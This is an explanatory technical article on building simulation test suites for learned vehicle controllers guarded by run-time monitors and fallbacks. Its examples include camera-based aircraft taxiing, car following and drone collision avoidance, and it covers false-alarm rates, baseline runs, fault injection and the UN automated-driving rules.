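# Test scenarios for learned vehicle controllers: baseline performance, intervention and false alarms

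## What is under test: the controller, the monitor and the fallback

A learned vehicle controller is a trained model, usually a neural network, whose outputs steer, brake or route a car or an aircraft. Its behaviour comes from training examples, so nobody can tell from reading the code how it will respond to a new picture. Many designs therefore add two simpler parts, a monitor and a fallback. The monitor tracks the controller or the vehicle and determines whether to intervene. When it intervenes, the fallback takes over, which may be a better-verified controller or a plain action such as slowing, stopping or turning away. Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance, and it is meant to keep the vehicle safe even if the learned controller fails.

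Developers first test such a vehicle in simulation. The tests must show how well the controller drives or flies by itself, whether the monitor intervenes when the controller errs, and whether it avoids intervening when the controller is sound. The tests must cover both familiar conditions and conditions absent from the training data.

An aircraft that taxis by camera is a convenient example because all the parts are easy to picture and many research groups have worked on it. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) still uses it as one of two benchmarks, alongside a car that brakes by camera.

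### One control cycle, from camera to steering

Boeing built an experimental taxiing system called TaxiNet for a programme run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. A forward-facing camera on the right wing takes a picture of the runway. A neural network turns the picture into two numbers: the cross-track error (the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline). A short handwritten controller turns those numbers into a steering angle. The cycle repeats with a new picture as the aircraft moves.

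*SAVER* (2024), which presents a toolbox for checking neural networks, gives the steering formula for a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres per second:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

where p is the cross-track error in metres, θ the heading error in degrees and φ the steering angle. Suppose the aircraft is 5 m off the centreline and pointing 10 degrees further away from it. If the network estimates both numbers correctly, the command is −3.7 − 4.4 = −8.1 degrees, a firm turn back. If the network puts the aircraft on the wrong side of the line and outputs −5 m, the command becomes +3.7 − 4.4 = −0.7 degrees. The aircraft then hardly turns at all, and it drifts sideways at almost 0.9 m per second. The formula worked as designed both times.

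The networks used as controllers vary widely in size. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) uses one with 32 neurons in its hidden layers, which receives a picture of 8 by 16 pixels once a second. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes one with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters, which receives a colour picture of 360 by 200 pixels. In the small network, the last layer and the steering formula are both linear, so they merge, and a single network maps the picture directly to a rudder command. The boundary between network and formula hardly matters to a tester, so "learned controller" can refer to everything between the picture and the command.

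### Why ordinary software testing falls short

Commercial aircraft software must satisfy the DO-178C standard. According to *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), developers must demonstrate that the software implements its requirements "and nothing else". To help show that it does nothing else, developers trace each piece of code back to a requirement. They also measure structural coverage by running the tests they wrote from the requirements and looking for code that never executed, since it may contain a function that no requirement calls for.

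Neither requirements tracing nor code coverage is an effective check on a neural network. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, points out that layers, neurons, weights and lines of code do not represent design choices traceable to particular requirements. The line of code that multiplies a weight by a pixel value is the same whether the network has learned to follow the centreline or the edge of a shadow. Full coverage is too easy to reach. Every picture goes through the same layers, so a handful of pictures can execute the whole program, even if the network's training data left out half the day. High coverage therefore does not reveal missing data or unintended behaviour.

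The remaining option is to test the network on pictures held back from training. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, accept such tests as part of the evidence but argue that they are not enough. A finite test set may reveal little about inputs it does not contain, and a network that relies on a coincidence in the data can score as well as one that has learned the task. For large transport aircraft, the industry aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

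Mathematical proof is the other route, and it is hardest for networks that process images. In 2023, Cofer expected that networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could meet the strictest objectives, but that complex vision networks could not yet do so. Three years later, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* still treated camera-based emergency braking as an open verification benchmark. Run-time assurance assumes that the network may behave unexpectedly, and instead requires proof that the monitor and the fallback work correctly.

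### Where a monitor can look

Cofer distinguishes four places: the network's inputs, its internal state, its outputs, and the state of the vehicle.

An input monitor checks whether the network can be expected to handle the current picture. The Collins Aerospace taxiing demonstration that Cofer presented included such a check, which compared the picture with the training data and helped decide when the aircraft could resume after slowing or stopping. An input monitor can misjudge the network because unfamiliarity is a rough proxy for error at best, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026). Networks sometimes cope with new kinds of picture and sometimes fail on ordinary ones.

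An internal monitor examines the activity inside the network. Valentin and colleagues trained a network to locate the corners of a runway during a landing approach and broke its internal activity down into 512 recurring patterns. Some patterns followed the structure of the runway, and others followed haze, colour or lighting. Their monitor uses 34 of the patterns to flag pictures in which the network has not found enough of the runway. On an artificial test set it reached an AUROC of 0.96, which means that a randomly chosen bad picture got a worse score than a randomly chosen good one 96 per cent of the time. Such a monitor can still pass a picture in which the network finds the right features but computes the wrong position from them. A given level of neuron activity is also hard to translate into metres from the runway edge.

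An output monitor checks the network's outputs against limits or against each other. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted an integrity check from satellite navigation to reject faulty outputs of a landing network. *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* instead uses an automatic analysis to work out which conditions the outputs must meet for the whole system to remain safe, and the monitor checks those conditions during operation. Steady, plausible errors are hard for this kind of monitor to detect. For example, a taxiing network that is always wrong by 2 m produces smooth, believable estimates while the aircraft rolls along a line 2 m from the one it should follow.

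A vehicle monitor measures the quantity of interest directly, without using the network. The Collins demonstration had three, each with its own estimate of the cross-track error. One integrated the velocity signal from GPS, one detected the centreline with conventional image processing, and one integrated acceleration. A selector continually picked the estimate with the highest confidence. These monitors would detect the 2 m offset, whatever its cause, but they cannot detect a bad estimate from the network before it starts to affect the aircraft's path. Their own estimates also contain errors, and worn paint could cause the network and the centreline detector to fail at the same time.

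Cofer asked whether a monitor and a fallback can be simpler to verify than the network they guard. This seems possible for estimating position on a runway, since GPS provides an independent measurement. But Dario and colleagues note that for recognising objects in a picture, there is no straightforward alternative to a neural network to check against.

### The switching rule

Most designs follow a pattern called the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues, and its use in aerospace to Sha, whose idea in 2001 was "simplicity to control complexity". The high-performance controller runs the vehicle as long as the simple fallback could still rescue it, and the monitor has to switch to the fallback before a rescue becomes impossible.

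The monitor must check whether the vehicle can still avoid a crash, not only whether it is safe now or will be at the next step, because a moving vehicle has inertia. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not crashed, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. If the maximum braking deceleration is a, a car at distance d from the wall and speed v can still stop in time only if v² ≤ 2ad. The monitor must use this inequality to decide when to intervene.

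The same reasoning applies to the taxiing aircraft. At 5 m/s and a heading 10 degrees away from the centreline, it needs 12.5 m to stop if its brakes slow it by 1 m/s every second (an assumed figure), and it moves about 2.2 m sideways while stopping. If the monitor checks once a second, the aircraft may drift another 0.9 m before the next check, so the monitor must call for a stop at least 3 m from the runway edge. At half the speed, 1 m is enough. This is one reason the Collins fallback had a SLOW command as well as HALT. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so fewer runs end with the aircraft stopped on the runway unnecessarily.

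Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, build the delay between checks into a rule for two drones flying head-on. The fallback is a sidestep, and it takes over when the gap shrinks to

D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

Here D is the separation the drones must keep, V is the top speed of each, τ is the longest time between checks and A is the sideways acceleration. The square root is the time a drone takes to move sideways by D, so the formula adds the distance the drones cover between checks to the distance they cover while the fallback acts. A monitor that checks less often has to intervene earlier, and it will interrupt more flights that would have gone well.

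*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269, turns this pattern into requirements for unmanned aircraft. The standards organisation ASTM published the first version in 2017. The standard calls the learned controller a "complex function" and the fallback a "recovery function". Designers must set predefined bounds that the vehicle must never cross, such as the runway edge, and a trigger threshold inside those bounds. When the vehicle crosses the threshold, the monitor hands control to the fallback.

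A run can then go four ways. The vehicle may never reach the threshold. It may cross the threshold and return under the fallback's control, after which the learned controller resumes. It may stay safe under the fallback but be unable to return to the learned controller. Or it may cross the outer bounds despite the fallback, which is the only outcome that counts as a failure of the run-time assurance.

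Control can return to the learned controller as soon as the danger passes, or only after a further condition is met, such as a clear path or a human's approval. Hobbs and colleagues call the first design unlatched and the second latched. An unlatched design risks switching rapidly back and forth, which ASTM advises designers to prevent. ASTM also counts a condition as covered only if some monitor can detect misbehaviour there and some fallback can recover from it. Even a perfect monitor adds nothing where the fallback is to stop and stopping is dangerous. Designers should not use run-time assurance to make up for a poor controller, which is one reason to test the controller without it.

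### What makes up a test

A scenario is everything a simulator needs to start a run: a starting state, an environment, the behaviour of others and a time limit. In the tests by Fremont and colleagues, a scenario fixed the aircraft's position and direction on the runway, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day, and each run lasted 30 seconds. A scenario also needs a criterion for success. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) requires, for the same task, that the aircraft never leave the runway and that it move towards the middle. A run can therefore fail Boeing's requirement and still meet the 2021 paper's criteria.

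These runs were closed-loop tests, in which the controller's actions change what it receives next. If the network steers the aircraft 1 m to the left, the next picture is taken from 1 m further left, where the network may do better or worse. Replaying a recording cannot show this effect, because the aircraft stays on its recorded path whatever the network outputs. In a baseline run, the learned controller acts alone, and the monitor, if there is one, only records what it would have done.

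The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the vehicle is meant to work, including the runways, weather, speeds and amount of traffic. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the controller's training data, whether it lies inside or outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues use the term only for unfamiliar inputs inside the ODD, and count everything outside it as an ODD violation. For the Collins demonstration, engineers deliberately trained a network only on morning pictures and then ran it at four in the afternoon. An aircraft that is supposed to taxi all day is inside its ODD at that hour, but the pictures its network receives are OOD.

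### The four outcomes of a run

Each run with a monitor falls into one of four categories, depending on what the controller would have done alone and whether the monitor intervened.

| | Monitor intervenes | Monitor does not intervene |
|---|---|---|
| **Controller safe** | Unnecessary intervention | Correct non-intervention |
| **Controller unsafe** | Necessary intervention, if it comes in time | Missed intervention |

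A missed intervention is a run that ends in harm that a timely intervention would have prevented. This includes runs in which the monitor acts too late. A false alarm is an alarm that leads to an unnecessary intervention. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe frames, runs or hours in which the monitor raises an alarm, and it means little without its unit. For example, one false alarm per thousand frames, at one frame per second, is 3.6 an hour. Classifying runs takes some care because nobody directly observes what would have happened without the intervention.

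Suppose a suite has 100 runs in which the controller is safe and 100 in which it is not. A monitor that halts the aircraft at the start of every run passes only the unsafe runs, and one that never intervenes passes only the safe runs, so both score 50 per cent despite being useless. If the suite instead has 95 safe runs and 5 unsafe ones, the monitor that never intervenes scores 95 per cent, which hides how useless it is.

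Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, make the same point about proofs. A monitor can trivially ensure safety by rejecting every new command, so they also prove that a well-designed controller keeps control. Needless interventions are a practical problem for pilots too. The US Air Force's F-16s carry an automatic system that takes over from the pilot just before the aircraft would hit the ground, and in 2016 it saved a student who had passed out in a turn. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot in a study of the system thought that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

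A suite therefore needs runs in which the controller makes mistakes and runs in which it works correctly, with a separate score for each. It also needs baseline runs, because a good controller and a bad one whose monitor keeps stopping the aircraft can have the same number of accidents. All of these runs should be repeated in unfamiliar conditions, where the controller may perform worse, and so may the monitor if it relies on the same camera or training data.

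## Building the suite and measuring baseline performance

A statement of the operational design domain (ODD) and a hazard analysis come before any simulation. The ODD defines the range of conditions the tests must cover. The hazard analysis identifies the situations within that range that could end in harm and therefore need the most runs.

### The ODD and the hazard analysis

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) works through both for a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A neural network must fly a wingman aircraft from a distance into formation with a lead aircraft flown by a human. The network learns by trial and error in simulation, with rewards for good flying. A monitor tracks both aircraft and the network's commands, and must prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside a permitted area. A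 safety pilot in the wingman can take control at any time.

The ODD is narrow. Flights take place by day, in good visibility, between a minimum and maximum altitude. The lead flies a planned manoeuvre with limited deviations. No other aircraft comes close, except one that takes photographs from a safe distance.

An aircraft above the minimum altitude can't hit the ground, so the suite can leave out mountains and only check that the wingman stays above the minimum. The lead may deviate from its plan up to a limit, so some runs must include the largest allowed deviation. The safety pilot takes over if an unexpected aircraft approaches, so a scenario with a third aircraft mainly tests that takeover.

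According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, the UN's draft rules for automated driving require car makers to describe the conditions in which their system works, including the roads, speeds, weather, light and other road users. A simulator has settings for most of these conditions.

Hobbs and colleagues identified the hazards using Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first list the accidents, which are the losses that the people responsible will not accept, such as an injury, damage or a failed mission. They then list the hazards, the conditions that can lead to those losses. Next they draw a diagram showing which part commands which and what information comes back. Finally they check every command for four ways it could be unsafe. The table applies these four ways to the wingman, with examples made up for illustration.

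| How a command can be unsafe | Command from the network | Command from the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Given in the wrong situation | Speeds up when already closing fast | Intervenes in a sound approach |
| Not given when needed | Never slows down near the lead | Never intervenes in a dangerous approach |
| Given too early or too late | Starts slowing too late | Intervenes too late |
| Continued too long or too briefly | Keeps turning towards the lead | Returns control too soon |

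STPA suits learned controllers because it covers hazards that occur while every component works as built, such as a dangerous command from the network. It also treats the monitor as a source of commands, so the same analysis covers missed and unnecessary interventions as well as the network's errors.

### From a hazard to a single run

One hazard is that the wingman comes within 150 m of the lead. An unsafe control action that leads to this hazard is the network starting to slow too late. In a scenario that tests for this, the lead might fly straight and level while the wingman approaches from directly behind, and the network must match the lead's speed before the gap shrinks to 150 m.

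A simulator needs numbers, so the tester replaces the words with ranges. The starting gap might run from 1,000 to 3,000 m and the closing speed from 20 to 60 m/s, with a time limit of two minutes. A single run then uses one value from each range, such as 2,000 m and 40 m/s. (All figures in this example are assumed.)

Some combinations of starting distance and closing speed make useless tests. If the wingman can reduce its closing speed by 2 m/s every second, it needs 400 m to eliminate a closing speed of 40 m/s, so it must start slowing at least 550 m from the lead. At 60 m/s, it needs 900 m and must start at least 1,050 m away. A run that begins at 1,000 m and 60 m/s therefore cannot succeed by slowing down, whatever the network or the monitor does. The tester should remove such runs or score them separately. Runs that begin just on the safe side of the limit are much more useful, because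 a delay of a second or two determines whether they succeed.

Testing ten values for each of six parameters in every combination would take a million runs, so most suites sample from the parameter ranges. The sample size they need depends on how rare the failures are.

Each run should keep a label that names the hazard and the unsafe control action behind it. The labels show which hazards have no runs, giving the suite a measure of coverage that structural coverage of the code cannot provide for a neural network. Cofer similarly proposed that engineers judge whether a training data set is complete by the scenarios it covers instead of by its pixels.

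### Writing the scenario in code

*RTAEval* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) presents a Python toolkit for comparing switching rules. Each scenario consists of a vehicle, the regions it must avoid, a learned or otherwise untrusted controller, a fallback, a starting state and a time limit. The running example is a car that follows another at a set distance. The untrusted controller is deliberately crude. It accelerates fully when the gap is too large and brakes fully when it is too small. The fallback adjusts the speed smoothly, in proportion to the errors in distance and speed.

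The listing below shows the same idea in simplified form, with its own names and figures.

```python
follower   = Car(position=0,  speed=25)    # metres, metres per second
leader     = Car(position=60, speed=20)    # keeps a constant speed
target_gap = 40
unsafe_gap = 5                             # closer than this is a collision
max_accel  = 3                             # also the braking limit

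controller = full_throttle_or_full_brake
fallback   = smooth_gap_control
monitor    = None                          # baseline run

run(time_step=0.1, duration=30)
```

The follower starts 60 m behind the leader at 25 m/s, which is 5 m/s faster than the leader. It accelerates until the gap is 40 m, by which time it is closing at 12 m/s, and then brakes. The gap shrinks to about 16 m before it grows again, so the run ends without a collision. If the follower starts at 30 m/s with the same controller, it crashes after about 5.5 seconds. Because changing one starting value can turn a pass into a failure, testers vary the starting state instead of running each scenario once.

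To add a monitor in RTAEval, the user writes a function that takes the simulation state and returns the controller to use. In the example by Miller and colleagues, the function simulates the next few seconds and returns the fallback controller if the follower would enter the unsafe region.

That forecast has to reach far enough ahead for the fallback to prevent a crash. In the crash above, the fallback has to take over within about 1.6 seconds of the start, even if it brakes as hard as it can. The collision comes about four seconds after that deadline, so a monitor that forecasts only two seconds ahead would detect the danger too late to prevent it.

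Scenario code also needs checking. In the published listing for the car-following example, the follower starts 5 units behind the leader, but the unsafe region around the leader appears to have a radius of 7. If so, the run starts with the vehicles already in collision. This hardly matters in a software demonstration, but in a real suite it would produce a failure that the controller did not cause. A simple automatic check of every starting state would catch the error.

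RTAEval records the vehicle's distance from unsafe regions, the time to collision, the share of time each controller is in charge, the number of switches and the time the switching rule needs to decide. In scenarios with cars and aircraft, Miller and colleagues compared a switching rule that simulates a single future path with one that computes all the paths the vehicle could take. The all-paths rule is more cautious but slower. With ten aircraft, it averaged 114 milliseconds per decision, compared with 50 for the single-path rule.

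The simulation advanced in 50-millisecond steps, so on that computer the slower rule could not have kept up with a real aircraft. A simulator waits for each decision before moving on, so testers have to add the delay themselves, or the monitor will look faster than it is. The published table covers only computing time, so it does not show which rule prevents more crashes.

### Three arms on the same scenarios

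Each scenario should run three times, once with the learned controller alone, once with the fallback alone, and once with the whole system. In RTAEval, this takes little more than changing which controller starts the run and whether a monitor is attached.

All three arms should also use the same random seed, the number from which a simulator generates its gusts, sensor noise and traffic, so that any difference between arms comes from the controllers, not chance. This works only if each source of randomness has its own seed. Otherwise an extra sensor reading in one arm can shift all the later random numbers, giving the two runs different weather.

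Suppose a suite of 1,000 scenarios gives these results (the figures are invented):

| | Learned controller alone | Fallback alone | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a collision | 40 | 5 | 9 |
| Average time to finish | 60 s | 110 s | 66 s |

The learned controller finishes in a little over half the time the fallback takes, but it crashes eight times as often. The fallback is therefore useful for safety, and speed is the only reason to keep the learned controller.

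Comparing the learned controller with the whole system shows that the monitor reduces collisions by 31 and adds six seconds to the average run. Because both use the same seeds, they can also be compared run by run. The whole system may have prevented 34 of the 40 collisions and caused three in runs that the network would have completed safely. An engineer most needs to see those three, which the totals alone would hide, because the intervention itself caused them.

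Comparing the fallback's time with the whole system's shows how much of the driving the network still does. The whole system takes 66 seconds, which is close to the network's own pace. If it took 105 seconds, the fallback would be doing nearly all of the driving.

When tested alone, the fallback starts from a calm state, but in the whole system it takes over when something is already going wrong. It can therefore score very well alone and still fail after a late handover. Testers can check for this with extra runs that start the fallback from the states in which the monitor intervened. A fallback that can only stop will never finish the task, so only its safety results are worth comparing.

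A real flight test can also run the first arm if a human provides the protection. In Have Raider, a 2015 US test programme with an automatic wingman, a collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have taken over. The safety pilot was responsible for avoiding collisions, according to Hobbs and colleagues. Such a record shows when the system would have intervened, but not whether its manoeuvre would have worked.

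Have Leash complicates the comparison because its monitor does not simply switch controllers. It filters the network's commands. At each step it looks for the command u that is closest to the network's desired command but still satisfies the safety constraints:

minimise ‖u_desired − u‖², subject to BC(x, u) ≥ 0

Here x is the state of the two aircraft, and BC is a constraint that limits how fast the safety margin may shrink. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it may not shrink at all. If the network's command already satisfies the constraint, the filter passes it on unchanged. A suite for this design must record how much the filter changed each command as well as how often it intervened, because interventions can range from tiny corrections to violent ones.

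Engineers can also switch the filter on during training so that the network explores safely. A network trained this way may depend on the filter, since it has rarely controlled the vehicle without it. The baseline run is then especially important because it is the only run that would show this dependence.

### What to measure when the controller drives alone

Collisions are too rare and too coarse to be the only measure of a baseline run. The crude car-following controller had no collision in its first run, but the ride would have been unpleasant. The gap swung between 16 m and 64 m, and the car switched between full throttle and full braking every eight seconds.

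Distance measures show how close a run came to harm. The simplest is the smallest gap during the run. Time to collision divides the gap by the closing speed, so a car 30 m behind another and 10 m/s faster has three seconds left. It misses the common danger of following too closely, because a car 5 m behind another at the same speed has no closing speed and therefore an infinite time to collision.

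Recorded driving suggests that both measures are useful. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that catalogues papers from UN meetings on vehicle rules, summarises a European Commission analysis of SHRP2, a large American collection of driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an AUROC of 0.832. Neither measure is accurate enough to replace crashes as an outcome, but both can be used to score the many runs that end without one.

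Progress should be measured alongside safety because a vehicle can avoid collisions by not moving. Measures of progress include the distance covered, the share of runs finished within the time limit and the time taken. Comfort is usually measured by peak acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Passengers notice jerk, and it can also be an early sign that the controller's interpretation of the scene keeps changing.

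Tracking error is the distance between the vehicle and its intended path. A suite should report the largest error as well as the average, because the average can be small even when the vehicle briefly makes a serious error. For example, if a taxiing aircraft is 0.3 m from the centreline for 29 seconds and 3 m from it for one second, its average error is only 0.39 m, although it exceeded Boeing's 1.5 m limit.

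A poor baseline makes later results hard to interpret. For example, a monitor might detect 90 per cent of unsafe runs and raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of safe ones. If the controller fails in 300 of 1,000 runs, the monitor raises 270 correct alarms and 35 false ones, so almost 90 per cent of its alarms are justified. If a better controller fails in only 10 runs, the same monitor raises 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only 15 per cent are justified. The monitor's detection and false alarm rates are the same in both cases, but its alarms look much more trustworthy with the worse controller.

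A high baseline failure rate also makes tests in unfamiliar conditions harder to interpret. If a controller already leaves the runway in 30 per cent of runs on a clear morning, a rate of 35 per cent in fog shows little about the effect of fog. Many of the foggy runs will have failed for the same reasons as the clear ones, before the fog had any effect. The effect of fog is far clearer if the controller fails in 1 per cent of clear runs and 35 per cent of foggy ones.

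Before scoring the monitor, a developer should set a minimum standard for baseline performance and improve the controller until it meets that standard. The standard should apply to each kind of scenario separately, since good results on straight roads can hide poor ones at junctions. However, a very good controller makes too few mistakes to test the monitor, and testers then have to plant defects in the controller.

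### A collision-avoidance suite in the air

Collins Aerospace, Boeing and Kestrel built a demonstration that covers several of these needs. As Cofer describes it, a test aircraft receives the position of another aircraft, the intruder, by radio. When a collision threatens, a neural network and a conventional backup planner each plan a way to avoid it. The run-time assurance system predicts the paths of the intruder and of the test aircraft under each plan, assesses them, and selects a plan, so it can reject a bad one before the aircraft flies it.

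The team ran four kinds of test in the demonstration, including ordinary encounters in different geometries, which would be the largest group in any suite of this type. Geometry determines how much time there is before the aircraft meet. Two aircraft that start 5 km apart and each fly at 60 m/s meet head-on in about 42 seconds, but if one is catching up with the other at a closing speed of 10 m/s, it needs more than eight minutes. Ordinary encounters also show whether the monitor accepts sound plans from the network.

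In another kind of test, the team used a defective network to give the monitor bad plans to reject. A third kind added a moving weather cell, which the aircraft had to avoid as well as the intruder. A weather cell has no fixed edge and follows no flight plan, so an avoidance route that is clear now may be blocked a minute later.

The last kind of test involved replanning. A monitor can predict only so far ahead, and a plan that is safe up to that point may become unsafe just beyond it. Replanning during the flight extends the period the system has assessed. A monitor that checks only the first part of a manoeuvre could pass a suite without such tests.

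Cofer's presentation is good evidence of what a sensible suite contains, but it gives no run counts or success rates, so it does not show how well this system performed. The tests it lists do not include fallback-only runs.

The team also analysed Boeing's network with Marabou, a tool that proves properties of neural networks or finds counterexamples. When both aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 m apart, the network always turned away, as intended. When an intruder approached at the minimum distance, the network did not turn away, which in STPA terms is a command not given when needed. A hazard analysis would probably suggest looking at oncoming aircraft, but not at that exact distance. Findings like this should go into the suite as new scenarios, because the analysis shows only that the network can make the mistake, while a closed-loop run shows whether the aircraft ever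 gets into a position where the mistake matters.

### What the UN rules require of cars

Two UN texts with different legal status now influence what a test suite for cars should contain. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) under a 1998 agreement (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). Each country in the agreement decides whether and how to make it part of its own law.

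UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It was still a draft in early December 2026, although papers from UN meetings that autumn already referred to it by number. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July 2026. The draft counts as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. If adopted, it enters into force the same day, except in countries that have objected or said they will not apply it yet.

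The January draft of GTR 26 requires an automated driving system (ADS) to drive no worse than "a competent and careful human driver" would, according to Connected Automated Driving's summary, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley quotes a more specific requirement from the draft, that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The system must also detect and respond to relevant objects and events, and try to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid. The draft sets no numerical limits for any of these requirements.

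The manufacturer has to supply the numbers that a test suite needs. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed guidance on how to do so. Under the proposal, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), manufacturers should explain how they apply the human standard, which they may base on a reference driver or on expected behaviour.

A reference driver can be a simple model, such as one that reacts after one second and then brakes at 6 m/s². If a car that is 10 m/s slower cuts in 20 m ahead, the model driver closes 10 m of the gap while reacting and about 8 m while braking, and just avoids a crash. A learned controller that crashes there falls short of the standard. If the other car cuts in only 15 m ahead, the model driver crashes too, so a crash by the learned controller is not in itself proof of bad driving. The reference driver becomes a fourth arm of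 the suite, run on the same scenarios as the other three. Its result depends heavily on the assumed reaction time, so the manufacturer has to justify that assumption.

Behaviour-based criteria might instead require the car to keep a certain distance or give way at a crossing. They are easier to check in a single run, but they can penalise a controller for behaviour that is equally safe but not listed in the criteria.

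The guidance that accompanies both rules divides performance into nominal, critical and failure situations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). The catalogue entry does not define these terms, so the definitions here follow usual engineering usage. A nominal situation is ordinary driving within the ODD, such as following a car at a steady speed. In a critical situation, the vehicle may collide unless it responds well, for example when another car cuts in sharply. In a failure situation, part of the vehicle or its automated system stops working properly, for example when a radar keeps repeating its last measurement.

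The three categories describe what happens to the vehicle, not whether the learned controller responds correctly. A network can misread the road in a nominal situation with every component intact. It can also handle a sharp cut-in well, making an intervention unnecessary. A suite therefore needs runs with both sound and unsound controllers in every category. If it tests the monitor only in critical and failure situations, it will miss the controller's errors in ordinary driving and most of the monitor's false alarms.

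Passing a suite also does not settle whether a car meets the rules. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the UN forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Simulation results are part of that evidence if the manufacturer can show that the simulator is credible.

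In September 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no specific assessment and some assessments have no corresponding requirement, as GlobalAutoRegs records. A few days later, Japan proposed a separate review of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decision. Its concerns included the difficulty of reproducing their behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. Both problems affect the suite. If a controller can respond differently to the same scenario and seed, one run in each arm is not enough.

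## Testing intervention by making the controller err

Deliberately causing a controller to fail is much faster than waiting for failures to occur. If a controller fails in one run out of 1,000, a tester needs about 100,000 runs to see 100 failures. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) reports that one simulated taxi run takes about three minutes, so 100,000 runs would occupy a simulator for almost seven months.

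### Four ways to cause a failure

A tester can train the network badly on purpose, for example by leaving half the day out of its training data. The resulting errors come from a real network and can be smooth and believable, which makes them a demanding test for a monitor. However, the tester has little control over the errors and cannot predict when in a run the network will go wrong, or whether it will at all.

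Testers can fully control the error by replacing the network with a scripted unsafe controller, for example one that steers toward the runway edge at the largest angle the aircraft allows. These runs show whether the monitor and the fallback have wide enough margins for the worst commands, although a monitor that reacts only to sudden changes may still miss a slow drift. They cannot test a monitor that examines activity inside the network, because the script has no network.

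The tester can also leave the network unchanged and corrupt its inputs or commands on a schedule. *AVFI* (2019), an early tool of this kind for self-driving cars, can inject faults into sensor signals, the neural network, and the hardware and software around it. The controller works properly until the fault begins, so the tester can measure the monitor's reaction time from a known start.

The timing of a fault matters a great deal, since a steering fault on an empty, straight road may do no harm. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) used machine learning to choose which faults to inject into two industrial driving systems, from NVIDIA and Baidu, and in which situations. Their tool found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, while several weeks of random injection found none.

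Finally, the tester can start a run in a state from which the controller has failed before. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) varied an aircraft's position and heading at the start of the runway and recorded whether it stayed within a set distance of the centreline. With a limit of 40 feet (12.2 m), about half the runs succeeded, and starts on the left did much better than starts on the right. Starts on the right would therefore make good tests for a monitor. They expose the controller's own weaknesses without altering anything, but only those that developers have already found. Retraining the network may also change which starts fail.

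Every planted fault also needs a baseline run, because some faults turn out to be harmless, and counting an intervention against a harmless fault as a success would overstate the monitor's performance.

### The taxiing experiment

The Collins taxiing demonstration used badly trained networks. Collins Aerospace worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, using a Boeing test platform called Deep Taxi. One network was trained on morning images and run at 16:00, and another was trained only on afternoon images and run at 12:00.

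Cofer describes three monitors that estimated the aircraft's position without the network. The system used the GPS monitor by default and switched to the camera monitor if GPS was unavailable or had the larger error. It used the inertial monitor, which was based on acceleration, only as a last resort.

A component called the contingency manager then selected NORMAL, SLOW or HALT based on where the aircraft was and where it would stop if it braked. An aircraft still near the centreline could therefore receive SLOW or HALT if it was rolling towards the edge fast enough. Under NORMAL, the network steered without interference.

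The system also had a monitor that compared each picture with the training data, but it only helped to decide when the aircraft could resume after a SLOW or HALT. The measured and predicted positions, not the unfamiliar light, triggered the interventions.

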